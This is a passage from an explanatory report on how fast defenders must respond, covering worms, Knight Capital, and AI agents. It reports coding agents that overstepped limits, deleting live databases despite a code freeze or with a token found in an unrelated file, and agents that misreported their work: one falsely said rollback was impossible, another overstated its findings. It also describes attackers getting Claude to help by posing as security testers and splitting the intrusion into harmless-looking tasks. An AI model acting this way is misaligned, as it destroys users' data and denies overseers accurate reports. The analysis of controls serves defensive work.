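Intrusions that never spread have no breakout time, even when they do serious harm. The best example is a theft that CrowdStrike highlights for its speed. A caller from a group called Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of an American law firm to share control of a workstation through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. After 2 minutes and 44 seconds, the intruder started a file transfer program, but a firewall blocked its connection. Ten seconds later, the intruder opened Google Drive, and began moving data there 4 minutes and 3 seconds after gaining access. The group takes only what it can reach from the first machine, including shared network folders, so it does not need to break out.

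The theft started quickly, but the intruder was still copying files almost 86 minutes after gaining access, and CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected the activity before the copying was complete. A response that took the full 71 minutes would have interrupted the theft 67 minutes after it began, in time to save some files but not the first ones. Whether that counts as success depends on which files the firm most wanted to protect. The firewall blocked one route out but not another, so it delayed the theft by little more than a minute.

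Online services make data theft easier because a single stolen login can open a company's files, email and customer records. CrowdStrike reports one such case in which criminals went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, without needing to move to another machine. An organisation's own AI agent would not need to move between machines either if it already held the credentials for everything it could damage.

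Until the 2026 edition, CrowdStrike's threat-hunting reports covered only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, so the data also left out many automated attacks. Future breakout averages could drop sharply if they include these attacks, without any change in how attackers behave.

Defenders can sometimes limit the damage even after missing the breakout deadline. While Mandiant was helping one organisation recover from a ransomware attack, someone there ran another infected program, which let in a second criminal group. The group moved to other machines and created new accounts, but the security team, still on alert after the first attack, caught it when it tried to collect credentials. The team removed the intruders within two hours of their arrival, well after breakout but with minimal damage to the business.

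## SQL Slammer and WannaCry, automated attacks before AI

Attack software acted faster than human responders long before AI agents existed. The fastest examples are worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without human help. In 2003, SQL Slammer infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and in 2017 WannaCry spread ransomware around the world in a few hours. Researchers measured both closely enough to calculate how quickly defenders would have had to act.

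### Slammer's ten minutes

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that a researcher had found in July 2002 and Microsoft had since patched. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. The worm infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

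Slammer spread so fast because it did not wait for replies. The whole worm fitted into one small packet, and each infected host sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 hosts in July 2001, had to open a connection and wait for a reply before sending itself, and the number of infected hosts doubled only every 37 minutes. Slammer did not damage files, but its traffic overloaded networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions failures of Bank of America cash machines and of data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington.

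The early growth of such a worm follows the logistic model, which epidemiologists also use for infectious diseases:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable hosts that the worm has infected by time t, and di/dt is how fast that share is growing. The contact rate, β, is the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host reaches per second. The factor 1 − i is the share still uninfected, and it slows growth because more of the worm's attempts reach hosts it has already infected. At the start this factor is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives a β of about 0.08 per second.

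Going from one infected host to about 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds at 8.5 seconds per doubling. Because of the slowdown, the logistic model has only half the hosts infected by then, but it reaches 90% after another 27 seconds.

With growth like this, the harm from a delay depends on when the delay occurs. In the model, a filter that took effect everywhere after one minute would limit the worm to about 130 hosts, while one that took effect after two minutes would limit it to about 14,000. The agent in the earlier example takes two actions a second, so it does the same amount in its second minute as in its first.

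Slammer spread more slowly than the model predicts because it ran out of bandwidth, not because defenders managed to slow it. Early on, each infected host probed about 4,000 addresses a second. After about three minutes, the total from all hosts levelled off at just over 55 million probes a second, about what 14,000 hosts would send at the early rate. Hosts infected later had to compete with the others for the same connections.

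Defenders responded quickly by the usual standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the network port that Slammer used, which was easy because little else of importance used it. This reduced the traffic, but the first filters came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable host. The team in Schwartau's example, which needs 9 minutes and 10 seconds, would also have been too late. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators had "no conceivable way" to respond at this speed, and that defences against worms had to be automatic.

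### How fast an automatic defence must be

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, used simulations to find out how fast worm containment would have to be. They modelled a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts scattered among the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses and each infected host probing 10 random addresses a second. After a fixed reaction time, every other host learned of an infection and began blocking.

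The study compared two ways to block the worm. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from hosts known to be infected. Content filtering drops traffic that contains the worm's signature, a pattern in its code. The researchers called a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, the worm had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable hosts after 24 hours. Blacklisting achieved this with reaction times under 20 minutes, and content filtering with reaction times under 2 hours.

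The 20 minutes come from the worm's contact rate. About one address in 12,000 belongs to a vulnerable host, so an infected host sending 10 probes a second takes an average of 20 minutes to find a victim. If defenders block each host sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because a signature taken from the first infection stops every later copy, so defenders don't have to keep finding newly infected hosts.

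Defenders have much less time to contain a faster worm. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes to limit the infection to 10% of hosts, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer sent more probes than that but had fewer hosts to find, so it spread about as fast as a simulated worm sending 830 probes a second. A filter would therefore have had to be working across the whole internet within roughly two minutes of the first infection.

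These figures assume that every host takes part. When the researchers repeated the simulation on a map of the real internet, gaps in coverage mattered as much as speed. With a reaction time of two hours, filters at the borders of 75% of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm infect more than a quarter of the hosts. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5% of hosts, because most traffic passes through those providers.

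In a simulation of a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep the infection below 18%, even when they reacted in less than a second. The filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable hosts, but the worm spread through the rest, which a faster response could not prevent. The simulation also favored defenders by assuming that they noticed every infection.

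### WannaCry's three clocks

WannaCry was a ransomware worm that appeared on Friday, 12 May 2017. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, then encrypted the victim's files and demanded payment. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, traced the first sign of it to 8:24 that morning, UK time.

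Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, and NHS Digital, the IT body of England's National Health Service (NHS), had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install it. The NHS still became one of the best-known victims. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), most of the infected NHS devices ran a version of Windows that the patch covered.

WannaCry stopped encrypting new machines when Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that its code checked. Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, puts this at about 15:00 UK time. Neino was the chief executive of Kryptos Logic, the security company where Hutchins worked. Snopes (2017), quoting the news site Ars Technica, gives a time an hour earlier, but Hutchins says he only got home from lunch at about 14:30.

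| Clock | Start | End | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to install the patch | 14 March | 12 May, 8:24 | 59 days |
| Time to the kill switch | 12 May, 8:24 | 12 May, about 15:00 | about 6½ hours |
| Spread meanwhile | 12 May, 8:24 | 12 May, about 15:00 | 7,000 computers in the first hour; a few hundred thousand to 2 million in all |

The figure for the first hour comes from testimony to the US Congress, as summarised by JD Supra, a legal news site. The total is much less certain. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the kill switch, but a few weeks later Neino told Congress that the worm might have affected 1 to 2 million. Counting is hard because many computers can share one internet address.

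WannaCry, like other ransomware, had a short dwell time because victims could see the attack. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, first reported problems late that morning. NHS England's emergency team heard at 13:06. NHS England declared a major incident at 16:00, about an hour after Hutchins had registered the address, and settled who would lead the response at 18:45. A national plan for a cyberattack existed, but nobody had rehearsed it locally.

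At least 80 of the 236 trusts suffered disruption, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The worm locked devices at only 34 of these trusts. The other 46 reported disruption without an infection, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution when no central advice came. These shutdowns added to the harm, even where they may have kept the worm out.

Prevention would have worked if the trusts had put it in place. The National Audit Office found that managing internet-facing firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations. NHS Digital had assessed security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. People were again too slow, although they had 59 days to act rather than a few hours.

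### Why the kill switch was luck

Before doing any harm, WannaCry tried to contact a long, random-looking web address. It shut down if a server answered. Nobody owned the address at first, so no server answered and the program carried on.

Hutchins describes what happened next in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). After seeing reports of hospital systems failing across the country, he obtained a copy of the worm and ran it on a test machine. The worm contacted an unregistered address, and he registered that address without knowing that doing so would stop the worm. He had registered several thousand others in the previous year, because criminals often use such addresses to control infected machines and owning one lets researchers count the victims. Shortly before 18:30, a colleague told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Only further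 tests showed that it had prevented the encryption.

Hutchins suspects that the check was a failed attempt to avoid analysis. Some test environments answer every request, even one for an address that does not exist, so an answer would suggest that the worm was running in one. But WannaCry always checked the same address, so once Hutchins owned it, every new copy that could reach it behaved as if it were in a test environment.

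Kryptos Logic objects to the story of an accidental hero because registering suspicious addresses was its normal work. The registration was routine, but it stopped the worm by luck. If the attackers had bought the address themselves or left out the check, the same work would have produced only a count of the victims while the worm continued to spread. Touhill (2017), a former chief information security officer of the US government, wrote "We were lucky" in *Written Statement of Brigadier General (ret) Gregory J. Touhill* and noted that the registration had cost less than $11.

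The kill switch worked through the worm's own code, whether or not a victim had noticed anything, so it was not a detective control either. In June 2017 it blocked about 275,000 infection attempts at an American hospital in two days, and Neino thought the hospital probably still did not know about them. The server behind the kill switch's address did help with detection, because the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used its records to notify victims, but those warnings did not stop the worm.

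The protection was also fragile. Attackers repeatedly flooded the server with traffic, and if they had knocked it offline, the encryption would have resumed. Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked the address, which would have exposed machines on those networks again.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Every copy of a worm like Slammer or WannaCry attacks in the same way, so one patch or filter can stop them all. An AI agent chooses its next step from what it finds, so it can try another flaw or look for a password in a configuration file if a patch blocks one route.

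*Internet Quarantine* has a footnote on polymorphic worms, which keep changing their code so that no single signature identifies them. In the extreme case, defenders need a new signature for every infected host, and content filtering works no better than blacklisting. In the Code Red simulation, that would cut the time to react from two hours to 20 minutes. Similarly, defenders facing an agent that varies its methods cannot list its next moves, but they can block the machine or account it is using, for example by quarantining the machine automatically. They must do so before the agent takes over one more machine, and the time that takes is close to what CrowdStrike measures as breakout time.

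An agent's steps take much longer than a worm's. Leading language models generate 30 to 400 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, according to MalwareTech. At that rate, a 200-token command takes half a second to almost 7 seconds to write. A host infected with Slammer could send 2,000 to 27,000 probes in the same time.

But nearly all of Slammer's probes missed, because only about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable host. Even at 4,000 probes a second, an infected host took around 14 seconds to find a victim. An agent that finds a list of servers and a working password may need only a few steps to reach the next machine. If it took over a machine every 14 seconds and started a copy of itself on each one, it would spread about as fast as Slammer did at first.

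A single agent working at that pace without copying itself would take over about 40 machines in ten minutes, compared with Slammer's tens of thousands. That would be a minor incident for the internet as a whole, but if they all belonged to one company, they could include the backups and the customer database, particularly if the agent picks its targets, which Slammer could not do. The pace is hypothetical and far faster than the average criminal breakout in 2025.

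Patching the flaw that one agent used therefore protects less than patching did against WannaCry. Limits that do not depend on the attack method work better, such as keeping backups on a network that the agent's machine cannot reach. An organisation that runs its own agents can also build in a kill switch and test it beforehand. Like the WannaCry kill switch that Hutchins triggered, it would not undo damage done before someone used it.

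## Knight Capital and deleted databases, when authorised software does the damage

Software can do serious damage without any intruder. On 1 August 2012, the trading system of Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, bought and sold shares that no customer wanted for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. In 2025 and 2026, AI coding agents deleted live databases using valid credentials, in one case within nine seconds. Faster detection could have prevented most of Knight's loss, but not the deletion of a database in a single step.

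### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and let customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched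 Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work.

At 8:01 on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system began emailing staff about a SMARS error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

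Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, so dwell time was close to zero, measured from the first unwanted trade. Almost all of the 45 minutes was time to contain. The monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, lagged when volume was high and did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. The account where the positions were building up also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. SMARS kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

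Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million is about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping SMARS after ten minutes would have limited the loss to $102 million and saved $358 million, or 78% of the total. The saving would probably have been larger, because the failed fix must have sped up the unwanted trading, so Knight lost less per minute early on. The estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

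Knight could realistically have disconnected SMARS within ten minutes only if its staff had not tried to find the fault first. They did not need to know what was wrong with the system to disconnect it, but Knight had no procedures for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, which is the kind of advance agreement Schwartau proposed.

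Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, about as much as the firm lost every 44 seconds during the 1 August incident. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders.

### Why the check comes before the order

The SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, almost two years before the failure. According to a summary on JD Supra, the rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have automated risk controls that work before a trade. These controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones.

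A check after the trade comes too late because the trade has already created an obligation to someone else. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but only at the price other traders would pay. Its loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. According to the SEC, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at a constant rate, they grew by about $148 million a minute and passed the limit in less than a second. No person could have responded that quickly, but a program could have compared the positions with the limit and refused further orders, without diagnosing the fault.

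Where a check happens matters as much as when. Knight checked orders for errors mostly before they reached SMARS, and the 212 customer orders were legitimate. SMARS created the error afterwards, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. An organisation that checks only the task it gives an AI agent leaves the same gap, because the agent may turn a harmless task into a harmful command.

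Preventive controls also fail when someone sets them badly. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. But one price limit did not cover opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, lists similar exemptions for certain order types among the failings in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

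An exchange trading halt stops everyone from trading a stock, for example after the price has moved too far. The orders that moved the price have already reached the market by then, so the halt is containment during an incident, while the broker's check is a preventive control. A halt protects other investors from a disorderly price, but a faulty program can build up a large position in a stock whose price moves too little to trigger one. The SEC found that in 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. In many of the others, a halt set to trigger at 10% might never have started.

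The two controls also work together. *A Return to Modesty* (2010), an analysis of the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, lists trading halts among the exchange rules that a broker must comply with before it sends an order. The broker's own controls should therefore block further orders for a stock once an exchange has halted it.

### Replit's agent and the shared database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds apps from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it to build an app whose database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then ran a single command that wiped the database.

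heise online's *Artificial intelligence* identifies the command as "npm run db:push", which normally brings a database's structure into line with an app's code. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible excuse without any record of why it acted. The same agent had already invented data and test results.

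Lemkin apparently discovered the loss when he returned to the app. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". One command did all the damage, so the time to harm was that command's run time, probably seconds.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that rolling back to an earlier state was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts dated 18 July that report the deletion, apparently at the end of the previous day, and the successful rollback. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have permanently lost data that he instead recovered in about a day.

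The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for both testing and the published app. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin's team had not known this. They had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it could still run the command, so the warnings were not a preventive control.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had started to separate test and live databases automatically. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the test database but can only read a copy of the live one. The change took time to reach every app, and Replit did not shut down the shared databases from its older system until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

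The agent can still reach live data in some ways. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit updates the live database's structure to match the agent's changes in the test database. If the agent removed a column, this deletes the column's live contents. Replit flags such changes and waits for approval, which helps only if the user reads the warning. The separation between test and live data covers only databases that Replit manages, so it may not protect an outside database whose password the user has stored in the app. An agent that can read live records could also disclose them, even if it cannot delete them.

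### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its live database on Friday, 24 April 2026, in a post on X. The hosting company, Railway, published an account a few days later, and the two accounts agree on the main events.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. The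 agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and deleted the live database in nine seconds, by Crane's account.

Crane told Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups on the same volume as the data, so they were gone too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Some newer PocketOS customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

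Railway also kept separate off-site backups in case of a disaster at a data centre. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made backups look unavailable and reports that Railway recovered all the data. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The database was therefore missing for about three days after a deletion that took nine seconds.

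Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had far more power than its task required. It also found the token itself, so preventive containment has to cover every credential an agent can find, including old ones in forgotten files.

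Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API did not. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes how a customer deleted the wrong volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back after the same kind of deletion, so recovery seems to have depended partly on what Railway was able or willing to attempt, which customers could not have planned on.

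After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that a runaway script or agent should no longer be able to wipe data with a single request. The company also encourages customers to connect agents through a service with a fixed set of tools, which Abdelwahab claims makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage by finding a token and calling the API directly. The delay is the better protection because it works whichever route the agent takes.

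*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. This count does not show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed safely. Recovery can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

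### Why quick detection did not help

| Case | Harm complete after | Someone noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | At the market opening | None; over $460 million lost |
| Replit, 2025 | One command | Apparently on Lemkin's return to the app | Rollback after about a day |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 9 seconds | Within 10 minutes | All data after about 3 days |

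PocketOS had a dwell time of less than ten minutes, about 2,000 times shorter than Mandiant's median of 14 days. Even cutting it to one minute would not have saved any records, because the harm was complete after nine seconds. Nobody broke in, so the earliest event to detect was the agent's search for a token it had no reason to use, and even an alert on that search would have left very little time to act.

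Detection can help when harm builds up gradually. Responding within ten minutes would have prevented more than three quarters of Knight's loss. Detection may also limit some deletions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If it deleted them at an even pace, an automatic stop after ten seconds would have saved about 43,000 of them. At PocketOS, however, one command deleted everything, so the deletion could not have been stopped partway.

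For a sudden loss like this, it is more useful to know the age of the newest copy that the agent cannot reach and how long that copy takes to restore. The age determines how much work is lost for good, and the restore time determines how long the service is down or incomplete. When PocketOS believed its best copy was three months old, it faced losing three months of bookings. Once Railway had restored the newer data, only the harm from three days of disruption remained, though the speed of detection had not changed.

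### Reversibility as a test for choosing controls

An action is reversible if the organisation can restore the earlier state soon enough to avoid serious harm, using something the agent cannot destroy. Many actions are only partly reversible because undoing them costs money or is possible only for a limited time.

| Action by an agent | Can the organisation undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
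| Changing code in a system that keeps every version | Yes | Detect the mistake and restore the old version |
| Deleting a volume that remains recoverable for 48 hours | Yes, for 48 hours | Detect and undo the deletion within that time |
| Buying shares | Only at the market price | Set a limit that blocks further orders |
| Sending customer records to an outsider | No | Withhold access, or review the action before it runs |

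When an action can be undone for a limited period, detection can replace prevention if detecting and undoing the action together take less than that period. This is Schwartau's rule again, with the undo period as the protection time. Railway's delay would have given PocketOS 48 hours instead of nine seconds. Crane noticed within ten minutes, so he would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel the deletion.

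A 48-hour undo period can end before anyone notices a deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody notices until 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the undo period ended 15 hours earlier. The team needs either someone watching at the weekend or a longer undo period. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days, which would be enough in this example.

The delay also does not prevent every kind of harm, because an app may stop working as soon as its database disappears, even if the data is safe. If the database controls something urgent, such as hospital admissions, an hour's outage may be the loss the defender most wants to avoid. Restoring the data would not undo that outage, so the deletion is effectively irreversible, and the agent should not have permission to delete the database.

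Longer dwell time also makes it harder to restore an old copy, because people keep adding legitimate records that a rollback would remove along with the mistake. Suppose an agent slowly corrupts customer addresses, and the organisation keeps daily backups for 30 days. If it discovers the problem after 10 days, it still has clean copies from before the corruption began. After 31 days it has none, and the mistake can no longer be reversed, even if the agent has done nothing new.

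Keeping extra copies so that an agent's actions can be reversed takes storage and gives intruders more places to steal data from, and privacy law may require an organisation to erase some personal data permanently. A company can still avoid most of the risk by letting the agent mark records for deletion and having a separate system erase them later, using credentials the agent cannot access.

An organisation has to judge reversibility by the exact route an agent will use. Until late April 2026, deleting a Railway volume was reversible for 48 hours through the dashboard but officially permanent through the API, although the result looked the same. The organisation also cannot rely on the agent's assessment. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and the agent at PocketOS wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The safest check is to delete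 a test database through the same route, with the same credentials, and then try to restore it.

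## Intrusions that attackers ran with AI agents, 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, some attackers were using AI agents to do most of the work of an intrusion. Investigators have since published the durations of two such intrusions, about 69 minutes and less than ten hours. A prepared security team could have stopped either intrusion partway, unlike the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. But the published reports describe the attackers' progress in much more detail than the defenders' response, and none gives a dwell time.

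### An espionage campaign through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

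The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Software around the model handed these tasks to several copies of Claude, kept track of the results and chose what to do next. The agents looked for weaknesses, collected credentials, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

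Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the systems behind it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and analysing a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude therefore worked 18 to 30 minutes for each minute of the operator's time, assuming the low ends of the ranges go together and the high ends do too.

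At the campaign's peak, the agents made several requests a second, but individual stages of an intrusion still took hours. They worked on several targets at once, and some of their work was useless. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the campaign on its own service because the activity went on for so long. It does not say when the first intrusion began or whether any victim had noticed one. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Banning an account does not remove the attacker's access to a victim's network, so those ten days should not be counted as the time to contain. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, which could have carried on without Claude.

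When attackers use an AI company's model against 30 organisations, the company can see the attacks as one campaign, while each victim sees only its own part. The company can't detect the campaign this way if the attackers run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines.

### A database copied in 69 minutes

On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intruder's commands. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser. The attacker collected cloud credentials from that machine, used them to obtain the key to a second server, and from there copied an internal database.

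| Time (UTC) | Step | Time since first access |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection | – |
| 18:24:14 | Starts collecting credentials | 30 seconds |
| 19:26:31 | First uses a stolen cloud credential | 62 min 47 s |
| 19:30:30 | Logs in to the second server | 66 min 46 s |
| 19:32:23 | Sends the last command to copy the database | 68 min 39 s |

The timeline adds up to almost 69 minutes, although Clark gives the total as under an hour and Security Magazine repeats this. The 69 minutes include a 48-minute pause between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials, so the attacker was active for about 21 minutes.

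Breakout took about 63 minutes if the cloud account counts as another system, and about 67 minutes if only the second server counts. Both are more than twice the 29-minute average for criminals in 2025. The agent was fast only near the end, when it got from the cloud account to the last of the data in less than six minutes.

The defenders' time to respond depended mostly on which step triggered the alert. They would have had 68 minutes to cancel the credentials if it had fired when the attacker began collecting them, but less than six if it had fired when the attacker first used one. A rule that flagged many requests from one IP address might have missed that later step, because the attacker spread 12 requests over 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

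Clark infers from the commands that an AI agent was choosing them. The commands included a note in Chinese ("See what else we can do") and formatted their output for a program to read. The attacker also guessed table names in an unfamiliar database, and one of them does not exist in the application the others came from. A person or a script could produce any one of these signs, but together they are good evidence of an agent.

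The case covers only what happened after the break-in. Security Magazine reported that the attack was entirely AI-driven, a stronger claim than Clark makes. A person may well have been involved during the 48-minute pause, since Clark thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. Clark does not say whose network it was, when anyone there noticed the attack or whether anyone tried to stop it.

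### Less than ten hours instead of two weeks

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a larger attack in September 2026. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker broke into a company's network as part of a ransomware attack and said in negotiations that AI agents had done the work. Unit 42 found supporting evidence, including parallel calls to several AI models and files that the agents used to pass information to each other.

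The attacker entered through a public interface, and an agent mapped the company's internal services. Other agents found passwords and tokens in the company's source code, which gave access to the system that held its most powerful credentials. The attacker also stole keys to the company's cloud AI service and used it for further steps at the company's expense. A person set the objectives and made the major decisions, while the agents chose and carried out the individual steps.

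All this took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would normally need around two weeks. The agents were more than 33 times as fast if that means two weeks around the clock, or more than eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour days. Nobody timed people attacking the same network, so the estimate supports the claim that agents save a lot of time, but it is too rough to give a precise ratio.

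One preventive control stopped the attacker from hiding a way back in among the files that configure the company's cloud systems. The company had protected those files against unapproved changes, and this protection would have worked whether the attacker took ten hours or two weeks. It did not end the attack, because the agents had set up several other ways to return, including login keys and cloud accounts. If responders had closed these one at a time, the attacker could still have used the rest, so Unit 42 recommends cutting off credentials, sessions and cloud accounts at the same time.

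### What the three reports leave out

| | Anthropic | Clark | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | Not given | 10 May 2026, 18:23:44 UTC | Not given |
| Time to harm | Not given; copying and analysing one database took 2–6 hours | About 69 minutes to the last of the data | Not given; the whole operation took under 10 hours |
| Time of detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not given | Not given |
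| Who detected it | Anthropic; detection by victims not given | Sysdig's researchers observed it; detection by the victim not given | Not given |
| Time to contain | Not given; account bans over ten days | Not given | Not given |
| Human direction | Chose targets and approved key steps; 10–20% of the effort | Unclear | Set objectives and made the consequential decisions |

These gaps make it impossible to say how often defenders could have stopped such attacks in time. In the ransomware case, the company may have noticed the intruder in the first hour and taken nine more to respond, in which case it would have needed a faster response. Or it may have noticed nothing until the ransom demand, in which case it would have needed better detection. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is better documented, but no attacker was directing the agents involved.

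All three reports come from companies that sell AI or security services. The companies chose cases that showed something new, so they would have left out attacks that failed early, such as one where the agent gave up at a locked account in the first minute.

### How common such attacks are

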